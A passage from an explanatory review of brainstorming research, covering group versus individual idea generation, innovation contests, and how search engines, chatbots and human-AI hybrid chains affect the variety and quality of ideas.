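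The finding about the best ideas is less secure than the one about the number of ideas, because an earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* summarised a working paper of January 2008 with the same title and authors, also about product design students. In that version, groups that worked together throughout consistently had both the best idea and the worst one, and Girotra advised using such groups when only the top idea counts. In both versions, working alone first and then as a group yields more ideas and higher average quality. Whether it also yields the best single idea seems to depend on how one measures quality and analyses a small number of groups.

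### Building on ideas and combining them

Girotra and colleagues also tested Osborn's fourth rule, building on others' ideas. Three judges sorted every idea on three dimensions, which for sports goods were the type of product, the sport and the main benefit. An idea earned one point for each dimension it shared with the idea just before it. Ideas from groups that worked together throughout had more in common with the preceding idea (2.41 points against 2.20), so members followed one another's lead. But doing so did not increase the number of ideas or improve their quality, and in one analysis it was associated with lower quality.

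This score measures how similar two neighbouring ideas are, which is only part of what it means to build on an idea. Someone who combines the session's first idea with its twentieth might earn no points, but two people who suggest a water bottle one after the other earn three points without building on anything.

In 2011, Kohn, Paulus and Choi directly studied how people combine ideas. *The much maligned group brainstorm can aid the process of combining ideas* (Jarrett, 2011) describes their first study, which put 108 students into groups of three at separate computers. The students spent ten minutes listing ways to improve their university, and only some could see their teammates' ideas. Everyone then received their group's full list of ideas and had 15 minutes to combine them with each other or with new ones. Half saw their teammates' combinations appear on the screen, and half worked alone.

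People who worked alone produced more ideas in the first phase and more combinations in the second, but judges rated the combinations from people who worked together as more useful. People who had started alone were also more likely to use their teammates' ideas in combinations, perhaps because those ideas were new to them. This is another reason to begin alone, besides avoiding waiting, since ideas that have been on everyone's screen from the start may no longer prompt new ones.

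The second study used brainwriting. Groups sat around a table, and whenever a member thought of a combination, they wrote it down and passed it to a neighbour, who rated its usefulness. The rating ensured that people read what they received, which an electronic list cannot do. The procedure was slow, and people working alone again produced more combinations.

The groups' advantage was in quality. With rare ideas they did better on novelty and feasibility, and with common ideas they did better on impact. One explanation, which the study did not test, is that a rare idea is hard to connect to anything, so a second person's knowledge is more likely to supply a connection, whereas anyone can easily connect a common idea. The groups did better on these measures even though the neighbour's rating breaks Osborn's rule against judgment.

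Brainwriting, in which group members write ideas on slips of paper and pass them around, can also increase the number of ideas. Paulus and Yang (2000) found that groups using this method produced more ideas than nominal groups. Members had to read one another's slips, which suggests that written exchange helps most when people attend to each other's ideas.

### Groups told to criticise

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2004) questioned the ban on criticism. In experiments in the United States and France, they gave some groups the usual brainstorming rules, encouraged others to debate and even criticise one another's ideas, and gave a third set no special instructions. In both countries, groups encouraged to debate generally produced more ideas than groups told not to criticise.

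This seems to conflict with Diehl and Stroebe's finding that the threat of judgment can halve a person's output, but their students faced silent judges whom they could not answer. People in a debate can defend their ideas, and everyone is equally exposed. Permission to criticise may also free people from worrying about whether a remark is polite, and objections can prompt new ideas. Someone who hears why a bus lane won't work, for example, may think of changing the traffic lights. Debaters still take turns, so debate doesn't reduce blocking. Nemeth and colleagues compared groups only with other groups, so their results don't show that a debating group can match people working alone.

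### Showing people fewer ideas

Online innovation contests can expose people to others' ideas on a larger scale. A company posts a problem, hundreds of people submit ideas, and the best ones win money. On many platforms, everyone can see all earlier entries. Participants work alone, often anonymously, and don't have to wait for each other, so any harm from seeing others' ideas must have other causes.

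Marketing researchers published five experiments on such contests in 2021. In the first, 540 people on Atizo, a European contest platform, saw either two or ten earlier ideas before entering their own. The main measure was the quality of each person's best idea, which was slightly lower among people who saw ten (3.38 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale).

The next two experiments varied the instructions as well as the number of ideas shown. Participants saw 5 or 50 earlier answers, then listed unusual uses for a brick. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that they were competing against the answers on the screen and others that the answers were just examples. In the other, everyone was competing and nobody was allowed to copy, but the instructions told some people that this meant they could not express their ideas freely and others that they still could. The figures are average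 ratings of each person's best idea on a five-point scale.

| Wording | 5 ideas shown | 50 ideas shown |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ideas are competitors | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Earlier ideas are examples | 3.06 | 3.10 |
| You cannot express your ideas freely | 2.76 | 2.51 |
| You can express your ideas freely | 2.68 | 2.79 |

Seeing a long list of ideas did harm only when people felt limited by it. Participants who saw 50 competing ideas said they felt less free to express their own, and this feeling accounted for part of the drop in quality. When the 50 ideas were only examples, people came up with more ideas and more original ones than after seeing five, although their best idea was not significantly better overall.

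Copying explains little of the harm, since only 34 of the 1,794 answers in the first brick experiment repeated an idea from the screen. The sampling explanation, that examples only use up ideas people would have had anyway, also accounts for little of it. The harm remained in the second brick experiment, where the researchers removed the 19 most common uses from the lists.

In a fourth experiment, participants saw 3, 10 or 100 competing ideas, and the quality of their own ideas fell from 3.63 to 3.47 to 3.42. Most of the drop came between three ideas and ten. That drop was larger for people who rated themselves as knowledgeable than for others, but the drop between three ideas and 100 was not.

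Companies can't easily make a contest uncompetitive, so the last experiment changed the web page instead. In three contests about university services, 828 people saw either the usual full list of earlier ideas, four of those ideas chosen at random, or a page on which a moderator grouped similar ideas as they came in. The average rating of each person's best idea, on a seven-point scale, was 4.36 with the full list, 4.49 with four ideas and 4.62 with groups. Both alternatives to the full list also increased the number of ideas. The gains in ratings were small, and the two experts who rated the ideas agreed only a little more often than they would by chance.

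Grouping ideas may help because, as the 2002 exposure experiment suggested, organised clusters interrupt a train of thought less than a random sequence does. It also reduces a long list to a few themes, which makes it easier to see what hasn't been covered. But the experiments assessed each person's best idea, so they don't show whether the contest's whole pool of ideas became more varied.

Baten and colleagues (2022) studied overlap between people in social networks. When people choose whose ideas to look at, many choose the same few top performers. Those performers are stimulating, but their followers all see the same ideas and tend to respond with similar ones. The researchers displayed follower counts to influence whom people chose, and varied how widely this spread people's attention. A moderate spread reduced the overlap and improved the ideas, but spreading attention too far made the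 ideas worse because it narrowed the range of stimulation. People did best when the ideas they saw were moderately varied.

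## 2023 to 2026: many people consulting the same source of ideas

Nominal groups do well partly because their members don't wait for a turn or hear one another's ideas. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan sit at separate desks and each ask the same chatbot how the library could attract more visitors. They still don't wait or hear one another, but the chatbot may suggest evening concerts to all four. Their lists would then no longer be independent, and pooling them may add few ideas to any one list.

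In Ahmed and Baten's simulation, listeners who shared a source became slightly more alike without interacting. Experimenters first found something similar in real people using web search.

### Searching the web for ideas

In 2023 Mercedes Oliva and Benjamin Storm published an experiment in which 297 people listed up to five unusual uses each for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin. Only some of them could search Google. Their ideas were more effective than the other participants' ideas, but did not differ in number, novelty or flexibility.

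Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, point out that Oliva and Storm had compared individuals and never pooled their ideas. In their own experiment, 244 students had three minutes to list as many uses as they could for either an umbrella or a shield. The researchers chose these objects because Google was helpful only for umbrellas, where the first result listed ten uses. A search for shields suggested only blocking attacks and hitting people.

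Google users listed an average of 9.72 umbrella uses each, compared with 7.76 for people without Google. For shields, the difference was not significant (5.88 with Google and 6.46 without). Oppenheimer and Patterson then formed nominal groups by drawing 10,000 random sets of people from each condition for every group size from 1 to 20, and counted the different uses in each set. For umbrellas, small groups of Google users had more different uses, but among groups of nine or more, those without Google had more. Thirteen of the 68 Google users had begun their lists with the same three uses in the same order. Of the 31 umbrella uses that only one person thought of, 20 came from people without Google, even though that condition had fewer people.

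For shields, groups without Google were ahead at every size. This is weaker evidence that a shared source makes people's ideas alike, because Google users' answers for shields were, if anything, less common. The groups without Google may have led simply because each member listed slightly more uses.

Oppenheimer and Patterson also pooled Oliva and Storm's data. Five people independently sorted the answers into categories. One sorted the uses of a nail into 22 categories, and another sorted them into 158. In all 20 combinations of sorter and object, the groups without Google gained an advantage as they grew. The same participants supplied all the answers, so these are not 20 separate tests, but they show that the result doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the categories. About 81% of the lists reached the limit of five uses, so groups of the same size submitted nearly the same number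 of ideas with and without Google. Most of the difference between their pooled lists must therefore come from overlap.

The evidence on quality is more limited. Of the 20 uses that Oliva and Storm's judges gave top marks for creativity, 19 came from people without Google. In the new experiment, the two raters disagreed so much that Oppenheimer and Patterson reported each rater's scores separately, and the results for novelty and creativity depended partly on the rater.

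### Stories, gifts and toys

A search engine shows everyone much the same page, so some overlap in its users' ideas is unsurprising. A language model writes a new answer each time and could in principle give every user different ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people, who each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked unaided, some could request one three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), and some could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without yet knowing which writers had had help.

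Writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty than unaided writers and 9.0% higher on usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable the story was. Writers who could request only one idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness. Before writing, everyone had taken a short creativity test, in which they named ten words as different in meaning as possible. With access to five ideas, people who did badly on this test gained about 11% on both measures. People who did well on it wrote highly rated stories even without the ideas and gained almost nothing from them.

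The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser calculated each story's cosine similarity to the average of the other stories in its condition, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These shifts are modest, and they don't mean that the stories became a tenth more alike. They arose partly because writers stayed close to the suggestions. Their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were.

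Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking AI for ideas, but when all writers ask, readers get a narrower range of stories. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they and their colleagues report the same pattern in humorous caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) studied more everyday problems with an older model, GPT-3.5. Participants chose a gift for a teenager, made up a toy or found new uses for things they no longer needed. Some used ChatGPT, some searched the web and some had no help, and each person submitted one idea. Outside raters judged the ChatGPT users' ideas the most creative on average. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical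 Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and reported that the advantage ranged from d = 0.32 to d = 1.88 across tasks.

Raters saw each of these ideas separately. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) examined the same ideas as a pool in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. The ChatGPT users' pools were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, a research centre that Terwiesch co-directs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The 45 comparisons came from only five experiments, so many of them must reuse the same ideas, and there were fewer than 45 separate tests.

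One task asked participants to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among the ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with other people's, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who worked unaided were all different.

### Why a shared source produces duplicates

In Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Meincke says that the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are $K$ possible ideas, all equally likely, and people draw $N$ ideas from them in total. Each draw misses a particular idea, say the café, with probability $1 - 1/K$. If the draws are independent, all of them miss it with probability $(1 - 1/K)^N$, so the café appears at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/K)^N$. The same is true of every other idea, so the expected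 number of different ideas is

$$K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}\right)$$

If ten people draw five ideas each, $N$ is 50. Those 50 draws will include about 44 different ideas if there are 200 possible ideas, but only about 32 if there are 50, so the number of duplicates rises from about six to about 18.

A shared source also helps each person find more ideas, as Google did for umbrellas. The table below uses invented numbers. People without a chatbot each draw five ideas from a pool of 200, and people with a chatbot each draw eight from a pool of 50.

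| People in the nominal group | Different ideas without the chatbot | Different ideas with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 24 | 28 |
| 8 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 44 | 40 |
| 20 | 79 | 48 |

The chatbot users are ahead until the group has about eight members. After that they keep repeating one another, and adding more people never gets them past 50 different ideas. The umbrella experiment followed the same pattern, and the groups without Google took the lead at nine members. Testing only individuals, or only groups of four, would have made the shared source look better.

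The formula allows one person to draw the same idea twice, which people rarely do. Correcting for this barely changes the result. Ten people who each list five different ideas out of 50 will have about 33 distinct ideas between them, instead of 32.

The assumption that all ideas are equally likely matters more. Suppose a model can produce all 200 ideas, but half of its suggestions come from the same ten. Ten people who take five suggestions each will then have about 33 different ideas, roughly what they would get from a source of only 50 equally likely ideas. A model can therefore make a pool repetitive even if it can produce as many ideas as people can. For the same reason, a very long list from the model might include many ideas that separate users, who each take the first few suggestions, never see.

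The formula also leaves out what people do with a suggestion. They may reject it, add ideas of their own, or think of something that neither they nor the model would have reached otherwise, so $K$ is not fixed. The formula also ignores partial similarity between ideas and does not measure their quality.

### How narrow is a model's range?

Comparing a model's ideas directly with people's can show how much the model repeats itself. The comparison represents the extreme case, in which users copy whatever the model suggests. Terwiesch and colleagues began with 200 product ideas from a 2021 course for MBA students, before chatbots were in common use. The products had to appeal to college students and cost no more than $50. In May 2023 they used GPT-4 to generate another 200 ideas, half from the instructions the students had received and half from the same instructions plus six successful ideas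 from earlier courses as examples.

Potential customers gave the students' ideas an average purchase score of 40.4%. GPT-4's ideas scored 46.4% without examples and 49.3% with them. GPT-4 and the students each supplied 200 ideas. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4 and five from the students, so an idea from GPT-4 was seven times as likely to be in the top tenth.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's ideas scored higher simply because it writes better sales copy. When GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, their ratings rose by less than one percentage point, which was not significant. They concede that MBA students have practice in pitching, so GPT-4's writing might help it more against people with less practice.

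Customers found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% to 37%, against 40.6%). The difference in variety was much larger, with GPT-4's ideas more alike. The average cosine similarity between two ideas in the same pool was 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for students. When the researchers had a model rewrite all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of this gap remained, so it comes mostly from the content of the ideas, not their wording.

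Terwiesch and colleagues then measured similarity in data from three other studies, one of which had two tasks. In the table, higher numbers mean less variety, and the ranges for GPT-4 come from different prompts.

| Task | Model | Similarity among people's ideas | Similarity among the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Unmet needs in reusing and recycling goods | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
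| Businesses to meet those needs | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences of an imaginary event | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The models' ideas were less varied in every comparison, with effect sizes from d = 0.38 for GPT-3 to d = 5.54 in one business comparison. The larger figure makes the difference look bigger than it is, because researchers calculate it from each idea's average similarity to the rest of its pool. Those averages lie close together, so a moderate shift can equal several standard deviations. The raw similarities are easier to interpret. It is unclear whether the effect was so small for GPT-3 because of the model or the task, since GPT-3 was both the oldest model and the only one the researchers tested on unusual uses.

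Real users may get even less variety than these pools suggest. A model that lists many ideas in one conversation can avoid repeating earlier ones, but it can't do this across different people's conversations. Terwiesch and colleagues found that a later model's pool became much less varied when they requested each idea in a new session.

### Writers who use the model as an assistant

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared people who had AI help with people who did not. Its effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. AI help slightly raised the rated creativity of people's work (g = 0.27, from 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants). It reduced diversity by much more (g = −0.86, confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40), but that estimate comes from only six comparisons in four papers, with 1,017 participants.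 Without the most extreme result, the estimate is −0.66. One of the four papers is Doshi and Hauser's, so the meta-analysis partly counts the same evidence again.

These averages don't account for differences between users. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, examined whether people with different backgrounds still contribute different ideas when they all use the same model. They recruited 318 native English speakers and 326 people who spoke 34 other first languages, most commonly Arabic. Each participant wrote four English metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room, and briefly explained each one.

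About a third of the writers worked unaided. Another third first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could use, change or ignore them. The rest wrote their own metaphor before GPT-4o offered five explanations for it. The figures below show how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others for the same experience in the same condition, so lower numbers mean more varied metaphors.

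| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers', and independent raters judged them to be about as good. When GPT-4o suggested metaphors, both groups' metaphors became less varied, and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. When GPT-4o suggested only explanations, variety hardly changed, and the non-native speakers' metaphors were still more varied.

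The differences are small, and the evidence that GPT-4o's metaphors removed the non-native speakers' advantage is incomplete. A direct test of whether the advantage had shrunk was not significant, so some of it may have survived. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, writers who had received only explanations from GPT-4o also produced more similar texts than unaided writers, because GPT-4o had made their wording more alike without changing their ideas.

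Non-native speakers who used GPT-4o could choose which language to work in, and 84 of 228 chose their first language. The metaphors from these 84 were the most varied, even after translation into English. But because the writers chose the language themselves, those who preferred their first language may differ in other ways from those who preferred English.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which shared AI suggestions also reduced differences between cultures. Indian and American participants wrote essays with or without the suggestions. The suggestions made essays more alike within each culture, by similar amounts, and increased the similarity between Indian and American essays even more.

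Dong and Yakura also tried to get varied responses from models alone. For each of their 644 writers, they wrote a description that included age, education and first language, and instructed a model to complete the tasks as that person. They used three models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human one, including the pool from writers who had seen GPT-4o's metaphors. The most varied simulated pool, from Claude, reached 75% of the unaided writers' diversity.

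Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words, widened the range only up to a point. GPT-4o mini's range widened further at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. The result applies to one very short writing task, but it suggests that the narrow range in the 2023 experiments was not just a fault of early models.

### When the chatbot is no longer there

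If a chatbot narrows people's ideas only because they copy from it, the effect should end when they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 61 students over a week in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024). Every day, the students listed unusual uses for an object and worked on a practical problem, such as new functions for virtual reality glasses. Half of them could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 from day 2 to day 6. Nobody could use it on day 1, on day 7, or in a follow-up on day 30, when everyone listed uses for a sponge.

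Students who used ChatGPT scored higher on nearly every measure while they had it. Most of this advantage disappeared on day 7, but their ideas for unusual uses remained more alike than those of students who had never used it.

| Day | ChatGPT available? | Similarity, students who used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 | Similarity, other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Yes, for half | 0.53 | 0.38 |
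| 7 | No | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 | No | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the narrowing persists for at least a month, but the evidence for this is weak. The day 30 test used only one object, and the choice of object can change the score a lot. Among students who never used ChatGPT, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 from one day to another. The gap of 0.06 is small compared with that variation. It would also be odd for a lasting effect to be twice as large on day 30 as on day 7.

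If the effect is real, it may reflect wording rather than ideas. The former ChatGPT users' answers on day 30 also had more strings of characters in common, so the students may have picked up a way of phrasing answers. They may instead have remembered the kinds of uses ChatGPT suggested, which would be closer to fixation. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Do better ideas make up for less variety?

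On average, Lee and Chung's participants had better ideas with ChatGPT. That helps someone who needs one birthday present for a teenager, because it doesn't matter to the teenager that a stranger elsewhere received the same gift.

A company that wants the single best product idea has to weigh a better average against fewer different ideas. Girotra and colleagues argue that the best idea depends on the number, average and spread of ideas, so the tradeoff can be roughly estimated. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 44 independent ideas will be about 2.20 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 32 about 2.07. Going from 44 different ideas to 32, as in the example with ten people, therefore lowers the quality of the best idea by about 0.13 standard deviations. Holzner and colleagues estimate that average quality is 0.27 standard deviations higher when people have AI help,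 which would more than make up for the loss.

The product experiment supports this conclusion, since GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best ideas even though its ideas were less varied. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that the less similar a student's idea was to the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less customers wanted to buy it, so much of what GPT-4 missed was unpopular. Students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and purchase score.

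But the estimate assumes that AI help improves strong ideas as much as weak ones, and the evidence conflicts. GPT-4's lead over the students was largest among the best product ideas. But among Dong and Yakura's native speakers, GPT-4o's metaphors raised ratings for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. Non-native speakers gained only in about the lowest fifth. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the most creative writers gained almost nothing. If a model mainly improves weak contributions, the average rises while the best idea stays much the same, which makes the loss of variety harder to justify.

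The measures of quality may also explain part of the disagreement. Surveys that ask customers whether they would buy a product favour ideas whose purpose is immediately obvious. An unfamiliar product might do badly in such a survey but well once people have tried it. None of these experiments followed an idea to market.

The comparison changes again when many people or firms will act on their own ideas. If nine companies all launch a Build-a-Breeze Castle, they have to share its customers, so each castle is worth less than the rating of one castle suggests. Average ratings miss this loss of value because raters judge ideas one at a time. The loss also grows with the number of users. Four colleagues with one chatbot might well produce a larger number of different ideas than they would without it, as small groups of Google users did, while several hundred entrants in a contest would probably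 produce fewer.

Individual writers also have little reason to prevent this loss of variety. A writer who stops using the chatbot can expect lower ratings for their own work, while everyone else shares the gain in variety.

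## 2024 to 2026: AI ideas passed along chains of contributors

When people consult the same chatbot separately, their ideas become more alike, but in those experiments nobody read anyone else's work. In a group, people see each other's ideas, and each idea affects the ones that follow. To study this, experimenters set up chains in which each contributor sees earlier contributions, some of which can come from AI, and adds to them. Contributors take part at different times, so nobody has to wait for a turn to speak, and experimenters can study the influence of earlier ideas without production blocking.

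### Do AI ideas stop a chain from narrowing?

For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues recruited 844 volunteers from 48 countries, mostly through a newsletter for creative professionals and a Reddit forum. Each person saw six example uses for a tire, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. They ranked the examples by creativity and then submitted one creative use of their own. Most people did this for several of the objects, and the volunteers produced 3,414 ideas in total.

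In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the low-exposure conditions, two came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, the free version at the time), and in the high-exposure conditions, more than two did. The AI ideas were labelled as AI in half of the conditions that included them.

The human examples were the latest ideas that participants in the same condition had submitted for the same object, so each new idea became an example for the next few people. Each chain started with ideas from an older dataset and ran for 20 people before restarting. Each object had seven chains in each condition. ChatGPT generated its ideas beforehand, without input from the chains, at about five words each to match the length of people's answers.

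People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied pool. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured variety as the median cosine distance between people's ideas, leaving out ChatGPT's own. They compared conditions using Cliff's delta, the chance that a high-exposure sample scores higher than a control sample minus the chance that it scores lower. Delta was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, so, ignoring ties, the high-exposure sample was more varied about 63% to 66% of the time. Showing people two AI ideas out of six had little effect (0.11 without labels, and no significant difference with them).

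The reported p-values of 0.001 for these differences make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ashkinaze and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 50 ideas from the same 140 or so per object and condition, and repeated draws don't add new evidence. Each condition had 35 chains.

They also measured how variety changed along the chain. They calculated the distances between ideas submitted at the same position in different chains, such as by the fourth person in each of the seven control chains for tires, and multiplied them by 100. In the control condition, this distance fell by 0.39 per position, or about 7 points over a chain of 20 people. With high exposure to AI ideas, the change per position was 0.53 higher without labels and 0.57 higher with them. The distance therefore rose by only 0.14 or 0.18 per position, so the AI ideas mainly prevented a loss of variety.

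Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people who see only one another's ideas converge, and that AI ideas partly reset this. That would fit Kohn and Smith's chat experiment, in which people who read many typical ideas covered fewer categories. But Ashkinaze and colleagues' measure compares people in different chains, who never saw one another's ideas. It shows that separate chains drifted towards similar ideas, but does not directly show that the members of one chain became more alike. The drift could have happened because each chain used up its starting examples and then settled on the uses that most people think of.

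The AI ideas did not make people's own ideas more creative. Ashkinaze and colleagues scored creativity with a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings of originality, whose scores correlated at about 0.9 with human judgments for these objects. Creativity did not differ between the five conditions (p = 0.97) or change differently along their chains. In a preliminary test, ChatGPT's ideas had scored higher than people's with the same model, so people shown AI ideas were seeing better examples.

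Labelling the AI ideas had no overall effect on creativity or variety. People who considered themselves less creative followed AI examples less closely when the examples were labelled, while people who considered themselves highly creative followed them equally closely with or without a label. Everyone read in the study's introduction that they might see ChatGPT's ideas, so people in the unlabelled conditions may have suspected which ones came from AI.

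### When AI systems also pass ideas on

ChatGPT supplied examples in these chains but never responded to anyone. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), AI systems joined people in the network and passed their work on to others as the people did.

Each network was a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, the contributor at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and rewrote it. Contributors were told to elaborate creatively and add their own ideas. Every network began with the same few sentences, in which a man called John cannot find his door key and then discovers that his cat has been playing with it inside. One network contained only people, one contained only GPT-4o and one contained both. Each of the 879 people contributed once, and nobody knew that AI might have written some of the stories. Another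 100 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

| Network | Average creativity rating | Change in rating, start to end | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.880 |
| Hybrid | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.860 |

The GPT-4o network started with the most creative and most varied stories. Its ratings rose further, but its diversity fell by 0.034. The hybrid network started about as diverse as the human one, but its diversity rose by 0.098, and it was the most varied of the three by the last rounds. Its stories improved over time, but on average raters found them no more creative than the human network's and far less creative than GPT-4o's.

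Shiiku and colleagues attribute the gain in variety to differences in how people and GPT-4o changed the stories. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key. GPT-4o tended to drop them and move towards dreams, dancing and the cosmos, and it kept returning to these themes when it worked only with its own stories. In the hybrid network, people's tendency to keep story elements offset GPT-4o's tendency to replace them.

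The way diversity was calculated may explain some of the result. Shiiku and colleagues compared the words in the stories, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one story and rare in the others. Two stories with the same plot but different vocabulary therefore count as different. A pool can also become more varied because it contains two kinds of story. In an invented example, stories about John's key are at an average distance of 0.8 from one another, as are stories about the cosmos, and the average distance between the two kinds is 1. A large pool of either kind has a diversity of 0.8, and a half-and-half pool has 0.9, although neither kind of contributor has become more inventive.

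There also seems to have been only one network of each kind, since each network needed 625 stories and each condition had 625 contributions. The three outcomes could therefore differ partly because of a few influential early rewrites. Shiiku and colleagues describe the hybrid network as half people and half AI, but their totals are 254 people and 371 calls to GPT-4o, so people wrote about 41% of its stories.

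A larger experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, addresses some of these doubts. The AI-only networks again lost variety over time, and the hybrid networks were again the most varied. People in hybrid networks also wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people, so the gain did not come only from adding AI stories to the pool. But a person who rewrites an AI's story keeps some of its plot and wording, so people in hybrid networks may not have had more varied ideas of their own.

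In the same experiment, networks that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, showed part of the benefit of hybrid networks. Creativity results were also better than in 2025. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues reported in *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies* that people became substantially more creative in hybrid networks, and that AI agents kept more of their variety when they worked with people.

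### Chains that search for one hidden word

A story has no correct ending, so ratings and diversity scores are the only ways to compare networks. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, used a game in which each guess has an objective score. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass" or "river". Each guess scored

$$201.69 \times \cos\theta$$

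where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors of the guess and the hidden word in an embedding model. The correct word therefore scored 201.69, and a word whose vector was at right angles to it scored 0. Players did not know the maximum, so even someone who found the word had a reason to go on guessing.

A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and usually a different player took each round. Each new player received only the best guess so far and its score. Li and colleagues compared chains of people, chains of only Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model from Google), and hybrid chains, in which people and Gemini each took about half of the rounds. In a fourth condition, one person played all ten rounds. People in hybrid chains did not know that some of the guesses might come from AI.

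Li and colleagues recruited 131 people. They also ran chains of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and chains that combined it with Gemini. The scores below are averages of the best guess from each round.

| Players | Average best score per round |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 62.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 69.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.74 |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.52 |

Hybrid chains also did better than human chains on this measure, mostly because they improved sooner. They levelled off around rounds 6 to 8, while the human chains kept improving and caught up by rounds 9 and 10. The best guess in each game averaged about 120 in hybrid chains, 113 in human chains, 114 for people playing alone and 95 for Gemini. The confidence intervals for the first three overlap almost entirely. All of these averages are far below 201.69, the score for the correct word, so many games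 ended without anyone finding it.

The statistical tests also treat rounds as independent, but every round after the first starts with a hint from an earlier round. With 50 games per condition and ten hidden words, chance could affect the results more than the tests account for.

The hybrid advantage came mainly from Gemini's improvement. Gemini scored significantly higher in hybrid chains than when it worked alone (d = 0.34), but the gain for people was small and not significant (d = 0.13). Working alone, Gemini tended to guess many words from one area. For "compass", it kept guessing words such as musical instruments, presumably because its best early guess was in that area. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the models in this experiment settled into a single strategy in 99% of rounds when left alone.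 A person who took over the chain was more likely to try a distant word, and if it scored well, Gemini could then guess words related to it.

Li and colleagues tested whether Gemini alone did badly because it received too little information. Showing it the full history of guesses did not help significantly. Letting each copy of Gemini leave advice for the next lowered scores, whether the advice was one word or several sentences. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score slightly, but not significantly. The two models may have got stuck in similar places, whereas people searched differently from both.

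Li and colleagues measured the variety of players' guesses as the number of different words guessed for a hidden word, divided by all guesses for that word. People guessed a significantly higher share of unique words in hybrid chains than in all-human chains, and Gemini's share was also higher in hybrid chains than when it worked alone.

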